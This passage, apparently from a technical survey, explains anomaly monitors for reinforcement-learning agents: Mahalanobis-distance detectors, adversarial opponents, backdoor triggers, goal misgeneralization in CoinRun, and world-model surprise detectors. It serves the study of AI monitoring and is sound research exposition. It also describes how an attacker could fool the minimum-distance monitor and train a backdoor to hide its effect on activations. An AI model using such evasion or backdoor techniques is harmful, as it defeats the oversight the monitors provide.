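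The outputs also omit much of what the features contain. If a policy has 64 features and four actions, its output layer combines 64 numbers into four. The features can therefore change in at least 60 independent directions without affecting the action probabilities. An unfamiliar observation that moves the features only in these directions leaves the entropy and the action unchanged, but a monitor that uses the features can detect it.

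### Measuring the distance to familiar activations

Zhang and colleagues first described their feature monitor in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and they call it MDX in the 2024 version of the paper. To set it up, an engineer runs the trained policy under normal conditions and saves the policy features and the chosen action at each step. Principal component analysis then keeps only the directions in which the features vary most, which leaves 50 dimensions in the 2021 version.

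The engineer next divides the saved features into groups by action. For each action $a$, the method computes the mean $\mu_a$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$ of the features. During deployment, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the current features to every group and takes the smallest as the anomaly score:

$$M(\phi) = \min_a\,(\phi-\mu_a)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1}(\phi-\mu_a).$$

The groups matter because a policy's features may form separate clusters. Suppose a feature is near −5 whenever the lander fires its left engine and near 5 whenever it fires the right one, with a variance of 1 in each group. The pooled data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A monitor without groups would give a feature value of 0 the lowest possible anomaly score, although that value practically never occurred in training. A monitor with the two groups would give the same value a score of 25.

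A two-dimensional example shows how the distance works within a group. Let the mean be $(0,0)$ and the variances 4 and 0.25, with no correlation. The point $(2,2)$ scores

$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 1 + 16 = 17,$$

while $(4,0)$ scores $4^2/4 = 4$. In ordinary distance, $(4,0)$ is farther from the mean, at 4 against 2.83. But the first feature often strays by several units in normal operation, whereas the second has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a value of 2 is four standard deviations from its mean.

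The squared Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. If two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point $(1.5, 1.5)$ then scores 2.4, while $(1.5, -1.5)$ scores 45. A monitor that only checked whether each feature was within its usual range would flag neither point.

To set a threshold, MDX assumes that the features in each group follow a Gaussian distribution. The squared distance of a normal state from its own group then follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In two dimensions, 99% of normal states score below 9.21, so the monitor flags $(2,2)$, which scores 17, and passes $(4,0)$, which scores 4. About one normal state in seven would score 4 or more, but only about one in 5,000 would score 17 or more.

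*The Relationship between the Mahalanobis Distance and the Chi-Squared Distribution*, a tutorial, also describes a simpler rule, which flags a point if its probability density under the fitted distribution is too low. With a single group, the two rules flag the same points if their thresholds are chosen to match. With several groups they can differ, because density also depends on each group's spread. Two points at the same Mahalanobis distance from their nearest groups can have very different densities if one group is compact and the other is wide.

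### How many dimensions to keep

Reducing the data with principal component analysis before computing the Mahalanobis distance can remove evidence of a shift, because it discards the directions that varied least in training, which the distance weights most heavily. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, reducing the data to one dimension would keep the first feature and discard the second. The point $(2,2)$ would then score 1 instead of 17 and would not be flagged.

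Work on image classifiers suggests that a policy's features may contain information that reveals a shift but doesn't affect the policy's choice of action. For classifiers, the standard Mahalanobis distance method assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) call this assumption implausible, although the method works very well in practice. They attribute its success to information in the features that isn't useful for classification.

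Keeping every dimension causes a different problem, because the engineer must estimate the covariance matrix from a limited number of recorded states. Each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries with 512 features, compared with 1,275 with 50. If an action occurs in only 50 recorded steps, its 50-dimensional covariance matrix has no inverse, so the monitor cannot compute the distance.

With slightly more data, the monitor works but raises too many false alarms. If the mean and covariance come from $n$ independent normal states in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared distance of a new normal state is

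$$\frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)}.$$

For $d = 50$, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new normal state would average 50 if the engineer knew the true mean and covariance. When these are estimated from 1,000 recorded states, the average is 53, which does little harm. With 100 states it is 104, well above the 99% threshold of 76, so the average normal state would look like an anomaly. An emergency manoeuvre that a robot has carried out only a hundred times could therefore trigger an alarm every time, even under conditions that training covered. Correlation between consecutive steps makes this problem worse.

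### Does the threshold mean what it says?

The chi-squared threshold applies to the distance between a state and its own group, but MDX uses the distance to the nearest group. The smallest of several distances doesn't generally follow a chi-squared distribution. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* asserts without proof that it does.

The error can only reduce the number of false alarms. The smallest distance can't exceed the distance to the state's own group, so if that distance is above the threshold 1% of the time, the score is above it at most 1% of the time. Suppose there are two groups with one feature each, a variance of 1 and means of 0 and 3. The 99% threshold for the squared distance is 6.63, so a state triggers an alarm only if it is more than 2.58 from both means. Of the 1% of first-group states that are this far from their own mean,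 half have values above 2.58, but these are close to the second mean and don't trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.5% instead of 1%. If the groups are far apart, it stays close to 1%. Genuine anomalies between the groups can also go undetected.

This guarantee depends on the Gaussian assumption, and there are reasons to doubt that policy features satisfy it. Rectified linear units never output a negative number and often output exactly zero. Also, if a policy always takes the action with the highest score, grouping the data by action cuts each group off sharply where another action's score becomes higher.

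Without the assumption, the false-alarm rate is much less certain. The average squared distance of a group's states from their own mean equals the number of dimensions, whatever the distribution. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives a false-alarm rate of at most $2/9.21$, or 22%, for the two-dimensional threshold. With 50 dimensions, the bound is 66%. Real rates should usually be far lower, but an engineer can't assume that a nominal 1% threshold produces false alarms on 1% of normal steps.

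The 2024 version by Zhang and colleagues includes a distribution-free variant, based on conformal inference, that avoids this problem. In basic conformal inference, the engineer computes anomaly scores for normal states that were not used for fitting and sets the threshold from those scores. With 999 scores, using the 990th smallest as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for a new normal state. This works for any score, including the smallest of several distances, so the minimum doesn't have to follow a chi-squared distribution. The method does assume that the new state and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of an episode are not exchangeable.

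### When the record of normal operation contains anomalies

Recorded data can include unnoticed sensor glitches and other faults, which inflate the covariance and can make similar faults look normal later. Suppose one feature has nine ordinary recorded values, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and two glitches of 20. The mean is then 3.6 and the variance 67, so another glitch of 20 scores only 4.0, which is below the 99% threshold of 6.63, and is not flagged. With the nine ordinary values alone, the variance is 1.5 and the same glitch scores 267.

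Zhang and colleagues include a robust version of their method for this reason. It uses the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator based on the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which corresponds to the smallest volume. The usual algorithm starts from a random subset, computes its mean and covariance, and uses them to measure how far each recorded state is from the mean. It keeps the closest states as the new subset and repeats until the subset stops changing. Running it from several random starts makes a poor final subset less likely. In the example, a subset of nine would leave out both glitches.

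However, the estimator doesn't distinguish faults from legitimate but rare situations. The last moments before touchdown make up a small part of a lander's flight and may produce unusual features every time. If the robust estimate leaves out those features, the monitor may raise an alarm at every landing.

### Noise, attacks and images from other games

In experiments on Atari games, Zhang and colleagues tried to detect random noise in the images, adversarial perturbations and images from other games. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an attacker calculates to make the policy act badly. The results were weak for images from other games, where the plain Mahalanobis distance was mostly near the chance level of 50%, although a person could easily tell the games apart. The abstract of *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*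 still presents the experiments as confirmation that the method is effective. The 2024 version of the paper adds tests on classical control tasks and simulated driving.

The monitor can give a low score to an image from the wrong game because it compares only features, and two very different images can have similar features. The policy network learned to extract what matters in one game. Given a screen from another, it may produce weak activations close to the training average, or a pattern that happens to resemble one from an ordinary situation.

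An adversarial perturbation has to change the features to change the action, which gives the monitor something to detect. But an attacker can evade the monitor because its score is a minimum over the groups. In the example with one group near −5 and the other near 5, an attacker can make the lander fire the wrong engine by moving the feature from −5 to 5, the middle of the wrong group, where the anomaly score is zero. Good results against an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor may therefore not carry over to one who does.

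### Opponents that push a policy into unfamiliar states

An attacker can also change a policy's activations without tampering with its sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied two-player games between simulated robots. They kept a trained policy, the victim, fixed and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. In one game, the victim has to run past an opponent that is supposed to block its way. Instead of blocking, the new opponent fell over and moved its limbs in odd ways, and the victim often lost its balance even though it could easily have run past. The victim did much better against this opponent when it couldn't observe the opponent's position.

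To examine the victim's activations, they used a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a weighted sum of normal distributions:

$$p(\phi) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the recorded activations, and fitting sets the weights, means and covariances of the 20 components. Unlike MDX, this method groups the activations without using the actions. Gleave and colleagues fitted the mixture to activations from games against a normal opponent. The trained attackers induced activations with a much lower likelihood under this model. Opponents that moved at random also lowered the likelihood, though generally by less.

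Random opponents also produce unfamiliar activations, but they rarely beat the victim. Unfamiliar activations alone therefore don't explain why the victim lost, and an alarm based on likelihood would also warn of opponents that pose little threat.

The study analysed why the attacks work and did not test a monitor. An average difference in likelihood does not give an AUROC, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, and the delay matters because an alarm is of little use if the victim is already falling. A monitor that tracked only the opponent's position might also have detected that the opponent was lying on the ground. The attackers were rewarded only for winning, not for keeping the victim's activations normal.

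### Planted triggers

An attacker who can tamper with training can give the policy a backdoor, which makes the agent behave badly when a particular trigger appears and normally otherwise. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, give the example of a malicious insider who adjusts a car's rewards so that the car ignores stop signs near a certain sticker. They consider a user who has the trained network and the original environment but doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like.

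An existing defence against backdoors cleans each observation before it reaches the policy. It records normal observations, finds the directions in which they vary, and removes everything outside those directions from new observations. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall, this removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen. Vyas and colleagues then tried a less conspicuous trigger, a missing tile that the rules would not allow at that point. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, so the change stayed within the normal directions and the backdoor still worked. The cleaning procedure also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

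They tested whether activations would reveal a trigger in another environment, a small grid world in which the agent must find a gap in a wall of lava and reach a goal. Extra squares of lava appear at random. The trigger is a cross formed by these squares and the wall, and it makes the backdoored agent walk into the lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, this agent reached the goal about 95% of the time, the same as an agent without a backdoor, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

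Vyas and colleagues recorded the activations of 256 units in the policy network during 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger. Many units had different activations in the two cases, and statistical tests found significant differences. At a 5% significance level, about 13 of the 256 units would differ significantly by chance alone, and the several samples from each episode are not independent. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of having the goal in view.

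The more relevant test is whether a detector can find a trigger it has not seen. The researchers fitted nine simple classifiers to the activations of 64 units in 10,000 clean episodes. At best, these detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger, with 3% false positives, and reached an AUROC of 0.96. However, a user with no examples of the trigger could not have known which of the nine to choose.

Even the monitor with the best result would raise mostly false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger and the monitor raises an alarm in 3% of the others. Among 100,000 episodes, it would correctly flag 92 of the 100 with triggers and wrongly flag 2,997 others, so about 3% of its alarms would be genuine. If each alarm hands control to a human operator, as Vyas and colleagues suggest for a car, the operator would nearly always find nothing wrong.

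A backdoor is in some ways an easy case for an activation monitor. Training rewarded the agent for reacting to the cross, so the network had to represent it somehow. The agent misbehaves only when the cross appears, and the user can record thousands of episodes in the original environment without it. The activations that go with the cross are then missing from the reference data and can stand out. The agent that stops its car on the ramp also learned its bad behaviour in training, but it does this in ordinary traffic, which any record of normal operation will include.

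In the scenario that Vyas and colleagues consider, the attacker controls the rewards during training, so an attacker who expected this kind of monitor could make detection harder by adding a penalty whenever the trigger produces unusual activations. The backdoor they tested had no such penalty, so the 92% figure applies to an attacker who hid the trigger in the environment but did not try to hide its effect on the network's activations.

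## Shifts that the policy's representation does not record

Training rewards a backdoored agent for reacting to its trigger, but it gives a network no such reason to track things that don't affect reward. If one of these things starts to matter after deployment, the policy features may contain no sign of it. The clearest example comes from CoinRun, the platform game on which Sedlmeier and colleagues tested entropy as an anomaly score.

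### An agent that runs past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they did not train on. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, hits an obstacle or has taken 1,000 steps. The obstacles vary from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the right amount to the same task.

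In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then moved the coin to random reachable positions. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralization, as with the warehouse robot and the old loading bay. The agent still acts capably, but it appears to optimize a reward $R'$ that differs from the intended reward $R$. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead show a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to make the agent competent, and some $R'$ that correlates with $R$ in training but diverges from it later. They think both conditions are common in practice.

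The success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that only moved right, with or without jumping, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels, the coin lies behind the agent, which jumps against the right-hand wall forever.

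When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer. But designers can add this variety only if they know in advance that the coin might move, and a monitor is most useful for changes that nobody anticipated.

### Asking an expert for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the moved coin to test several monitors. The researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with the coin in random places, and whenever its monitor raised an alarm, the expert chose the action for that step. The researchers ran each variant on 1,000 level seeds and compared how often the agent reached the coin at a given rate of asking for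 help. They did not specify how heavily to penalize a request for help.

The researchers' first five monitors used the agent's action outputs. One triggered a request for help when the most likely action had a low probability, and another when that action had a low logit (its score before the softmax). Two more used the same measures for the action the agent sampled, and the fifth triggered a request when the entropy of the action distribution was high. To set the thresholds, the researchers ran the agent on training levels and took percentiles of each measure. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability would make the agent ask for help on a fifth of its training steps.

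The agent got the coin more often with any of the five monitors than without help, even when it rarely asked for help, and no monitor was significantly better than the others. But the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall. It rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of the level, the only situation that had never occurred in training.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects at the wall that the level has not ended with a reward. A simpler explanation is that the agent had almost no practice at standing by the wall without a coin there, because in training the coin lay beside the wall and touching the coin ended the level. That alone could make its action probabilities uncertain at the wall, whether or not the network represents coins.

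The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains its own small network $\psi$ on normal inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. In its basic form, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \psi(x_i) - c \rVert^2,$$

usually with a penalty on large weights, so that the outputs for normal inputs gather closely around a fixed point $c$. The anomaly score of a new input is its distance from $c$. The Mahalanobis distance takes the policy features as they are, whereas Deep SVDD learns a new representation in which normal inputs lie close together. Nothing in this training forces an abnormal input to land far from $c$. If $\psi$ does not respond to whatever has changed, the input gets a normal score.

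Trinh and colleagues fitted one Deep SVDD detector to images from the training levels and another to the agent's policy features on those levels. They expected a coin in the middle of the level to raise the score as soon as it appeared. The image detector barely improved on the action-based monitors, and Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Another CoinRun agent, studied in *Understanding RL Vision*, received images of 64 by 64 pixels. A coin four pixels across would cover 0.4% of such an image.

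The detector on policy features did clearly better, but it only matched a random baseline that asked for help with the same probability at every step. That baseline also beat all five action-based monitors by a significant margin. The feature-based detector spread its requests over the whole level, and the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the coin appearing in the middle.

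Random asking works because some of the requests come early, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. By the time the agent reaches the wall, it has already passed the coin. The expert also controls only one step per request, so the agent may well run back to the wall afterwards. A monitor can therefore make an agent more successful without detecting anything, as Trinh and colleagues' comparison with random asking showed.

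### What a helper could learn from the features

To find out how much the monitors could improve, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two helpers that decide at every step whether the agent or the expert acts. One helper received the raw images, and the other received the agent's policy features. The helpers trained on the levels with moved coins, which are the deployment conditions, so neither could serve as a real monitor. Both did far better than any of the monitors, and better than the expert playing alone.

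| Helper's input | Asked with coin in view | Asked without coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Policy features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The helper with images had learned to call the expert when it saw the coin. The helper with policy features called the expert more than twice as often when no coin was in view. It tended to call near ledges, where the agent on its own might jump over a coin. Many of the moved coins lay on ledges, so this strategy works well even for a helper that cannot tell whether a coin is there.

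Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence, which would explain why neither the action-based monitors nor Deep SVDD on the features reacted to it. During training, moving right was the best action whether or not the coin was in view, so representing the coin did not increase the policy's reward. Representing the coin would be more useful to a network that learns to predict the next image, as some world models do.

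### A limit on every feature-based detector

If the features do omit the coin, a better detection algorithm would not help, because no detector that uses only the features can detect a change they don't record.

Let $P$ be the distribution of observations in training and $Q$ the distribution after a shift. The policy turns these into two distributions of features, $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes:

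$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\phi, Q_\phi) = \max_A \,\lvert Q_\phi(A) - P_\phi(A) \rvert.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector that uses only the features raises an alarm when they fall in some region $A$. Its false-positive rate is $P_\phi(A)$ and its true-positive rate is $Q_\phi(A)$, so the difference between them cannot exceed the total variation distance:

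$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_\phi, Q_\phi) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The second inequality holds because anyone who has the observation can compute the features from it and run the same detector. A monitor with access to the observations can therefore do at least as well as one with the features, provided it uses the right algorithm. Randomizing the alarm does not exceed the limit, since a random alarm is an average over several regions $A$.

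If a shift leaves the distribution of features unchanged, the total variation distance between the normal and shifted distributions is 0, and any detector that relies on those features has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever algorithm it uses. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate then catches 5% of the shifted cases, and to catch half of them it would have to raise an alarm in half of the normal cases too.

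Suppose that one shifted frame in ten produces features that never occur in training, while the other nine look normal. The total variation distance between the training and shifted feature distributions is then 0.1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, no detector that uses only these features can flag more than 15% of the shifted frames. For a distance $d$, the AUROC is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + d - \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$, which is 0.595 here.

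A monitor may also combine many steps. The same limit then applies to whole sequences of features, and small differences at each step can add up to a large one. But if the features do not respond to the coin at all, the agent behaves as if the coin were not there, and no differences accumulate while it runs past. The sequences differ from those in training only when the level fails to end at the wall, or ends early because the agent hit the coin by accident. Trinh and colleagues' action-based monitors triggered most of their requests for help at the wall.

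Those monitors detected little. When the threshold was set so that $p$ percent of training steps crossed it, the agent asked on very nearly $p$ percent of the steps in the new levels, as it would using a score with no detecting power. This comparison slightly understates the monitors' ability, because many steps in a level with a moved coin look the same as in training, and even a perfect coin detector would not flag those.

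A detector can fall well short of the limit. Deep SVDD on raw images gained little, even though its input included the coin.

### Is the coin really missing from the features?

The second helper's behaviour is only indirect evidence about whether the policy's representation records the coin. The helper learned to ask in ways that worked well on these levels. If asking near ledges was good enough, training would have done little to make it also use a faint or awkwardly encoded sign of the coin.

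The request rates also rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the features have the same distribution whether or not the coin is in view. The helper's decisions depended only on the features, and its request rates with and without the coin in view differed by 7.3 percentage points. If those rates are averages over frames, the inequality above implies that the feature distributions for the two groups of frames have a total variation distance of at least 0.073. But frames with a coin also differ from other frames in their scenery, perhaps in how many ledges they contain, and this could account for the whole difference.

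One direct test is to take a frame, erase the coin, and compare the features before and after. If they are the same, no detector that reads the features of that frame can react to the coin. Another is a probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes as a lightweight classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a network's activations to predict some property. Here the property would be whether the coin is in view:

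$$P(\text{coin} \mid \phi) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top \phi + b)}}.$$

The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled frames and tests the probe on new ones. The test frames should have matching scenery with and without the coin, or the probe may score well by detecting ledges. It also helps to know how easy the property is to predict from the observations alone. For example, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* compared probes on an agent's activations with probes on its raw observations. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form.

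*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) warns against confusing information that a probe can recover with information that the network uses. A monitor only needs information that can be recovered, so if a probe can recover the coin from the features, a monitor could use it even though the policy does not. But the monitor would have to find the coin without labels, and a faint trace of it could easily be lost among larger, normal variations.

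Trinh and colleagues did not report a probe of this kind. The nearest evidence on CoinRun comes from the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, and it is mixed. Their agents included a value network, or critic, which shares its lower layers with the policy. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's average estimate. But when the researchers computed which pixels most influenced the estimate, the coin occasionally stood out, along with enemies and, above all, the wall at the end of the level. The shared layers must therefore have passed on some information about those pixels.

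Their agents also missed the moved coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have. If the coin had left no trace in the features, the agents would have missed it as often as that policy. Trinh and colleagues studied different agents, and the gap could partly reflect how the baseline was calculated. Still, a weak trace of the coin fits the evidence from both studies better than no trace.

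An agent can also pursue the wrong goal while its network represents the right one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent from Langosco and colleagues that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

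Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations in 200 mazes with those from a different maze. At the point where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

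The policy features must have changed whenever the action probabilities did, so information about the cheese reaches the layer a monitor would read, at least in some situations, though Mini and colleagues did not test a monitor. The result probably differs from CoinRun because the cheese moved around within its corner during training, so knowing its position helped the agent earn reward, whereas the coin's position relative to the end of the level never changed.

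Existing methods could test this explanation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a version of CoinRun in which the experimenter sets how far from the end of the level the coin may lie during training. Probing agents trained with different ranges would show how much the coin's position must vary before the features record the coin. The work would be modest. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training probes on the internal state of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, using 3,000 episodes to fit the probes and 1,000 to test them.

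### Nineteen other environments

A single game is limited evidence about policy features in general. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison with YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when an expert should take over from an agent. The paper reports results for 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The grid-world and game agents learned by reinforcement learning, but the robot policies learned by imitating 100 demonstrations. A method's score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, combined over several penalty sizes.

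YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but it shifts from easy levels to hard ones without moving the coin. In the other environments, grids get larger, games get harder, and robots encounter objects with new shapes or colours. The benchmark therefore tests how useful the features are under a range of shifts, most of which do not involve a misgeneralized goal.

No deployable method was clearly the best. Even the most successful ones came first in only three of the 19 environments, and asking at random at a preset rate beat more sophisticated methods in several. Monitors based on the action outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in Trinh and colleagues' experiment.

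That last result should be read with some caution. The researchers used a software library's default settings for Deep SVDD rather than tuning it. The appendix also says that the agent hands over to the expert when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would mean asking for help in the most normal situations. The main text describes the sensible rule, so this is probably a writing error. If the code does the same thing, the comparison doesn't show how well Deep SVDD works.

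To compare the inputs, Danesh and colleagues trained helpers in the test conditions, as in the earlier study, using every combination of raw observations, hidden features and action probabilities. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers whose input included the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal representations. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that an agent trained only to do its task does not acquire useful, easily extractable information about its own uncertainty.

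The gap was larger in the games and robot tasks, where the agent sees images, than in the grid worlds, where the observation is already a compact description of the scene and the policy has less to discard. This would be expected if policies discard whatever training did not make useful. But a helper that receives images also trains its own vision network to decide when to ask, while a helper that receives only features relies on what another network learned for another purpose. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how hard the information is to extract from the features.

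The helpers' scores also show that monitors do not use all the information available to them. In one robot task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, a helper that received only the action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best deployable method, a fixed threshold on the same kind of output, scored 0.73. The helper was trained with the expert in the test conditions, so a monitor fitted only to normal data may not be able to close that gap.

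## Surprise in the latent states of a world model

Some agents contain a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the past and the agent's action. A world model that also has to predict images is more likely than the policy to represent details such as the coin in CoinRun. After deployment, a monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what the sensors record.

### One estimate before the image, one after

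*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns to play Atari games inside a world model. The model describes the agent's situation with a latent state, a compact code of 32 variables that each take one of 32 values. It also keeps a summary of the past, $h_t$, which a recurrent network computes from the previous summary, latent state and action.

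At each step the model estimates the current latent state $z_t$ twice. The prior, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, uses only the history $h_t$, while the posterior, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, also uses the current image $x_t$. Training shapes the posterior so that the network can use it to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training also pulls the two estimates together, mostly by improving the prior. The policy then learns from 15-step sequences that the model generates with the prior alone. In deployment the agent already computes the posterior for the policy to act on, so a monitor only has to compute the prior.

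The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two estimates are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability an observer gave it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ as how much more surprise, on average, an observer who believes $Q$ has than one who believes $P$ when the outcomes follow $P$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

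Suppose an agent turns a key, and the prior gives a 90% probability that the door is now open. If the image shows an open door, the posterior probability of "open" might rise to 99%, and the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.07. If the image shows a closed door and the posterior probability of "open" drops to 1%, the divergence is 2.22. The order of the distributions matters, because swapping them in the second case gives 3.82.

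The model's surprise at the image is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) reports that this surprise grows in proportion to the noise injected into a sensor, and uses it to reject faulty sensors.

### A threshold that nobody has to set

A monitor that uses surprise still needs to know how much is too much, and the normal level differs between tasks and between moments in a task. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, compute a new limit at every step by running the model with its history removed. They replace $h_t$ with an empty history $h_0$ and obtain two more estimates of the latent state, one from the image alone and one from no information at all. The monitor treats the step as normal if

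$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)]}_{\text{surprise}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)]}_{\text{against no information}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]}_{\text{against the image alone}}$$

and raises an alarm otherwise.

The first term on the right is large when the estimate from the history and image together differs greatly from a guess made without either. The second is small when the image alone gives nearly the same estimate as the image with the history. Suppose the surprise is 0.4 and the two terms are 3.0 and 1.0. The limit is then 2.0, and the step passes. After a change in the environment, the surprise might be 2.5 and the terms 2.0 and 1.5, so the limit falls to 0.5 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the second term exceeds the first, the limit is negative and an alarm is certain, because surprise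 can't be negative.

The rule is easier to interpret after some algebra. Writing out the divergences and cancelling the shared terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z_t|h_t,x_t)}{p(z_t|h_t)}\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z_t|h_0,x_t)}{p(z_t|h_0)}\right],$$

where both averages are over the posterior. The left side measures how much the image adds for an agent that knows its history, and the right side roughly how much it would add for an agent that doesn't. A good history makes the next image more predictable, so normally the left side should be smaller.

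Both sides of the rule come from the same trained network at the same step, so an engineer doesn't need examples of faults or a guess about their size. But an operator who gets too many false alarms can't adjust the rule, as they could by raising an ordinary threshold.

### Results in 41 altered environments

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents in nine environments: a small grid world from the MiniGrid suite where the agent needs a key to open a door, four Atari games, and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite. They then changed the environments without retraining the agents. Doors stopped opening, cars became invisible, joints stiffened, and images filled with noise. According to the main text, they recorded 300 episodes for each change, though an appendix describes the sample as 50,000 steps.

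The researchers compared the method with two others. One turns the prior and the posterior back into images and raises an alarm if the average difference between their pixels is too large. The other, RIQN, uses dynamics models trained separately from the agent. Both need thresholds, which the researchers tuned for each environment.

The KL method had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate was 52% in the grid world, between 17% and 43% in the Atari games, and as high as 68% on a task where a cart balances a pole. If these rates are per step, even 1% would mean about ten false alarms in a 1,000-step episode.

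The table gives a selection of the results, with the average delay in steps followed by the AUROC.

| Change | KL method | Pixel comparison | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01; ≥ 0.99 | 2.3; ≥ 0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Kangaroo: player jumps to another floor | 9.9; 0.79 | 85; 0.28 | 166; 0.54 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 53; 0.71 | 23; 0.61 | 348; 0.51 |
| Cartpole: pole becomes heavier | 52; 0.80 | 45; 0.53 | 6.2; 0.92 |
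| Humanoid: friction increases | 60; 0.75 | 17; 0.85 | 53; 0.55 |
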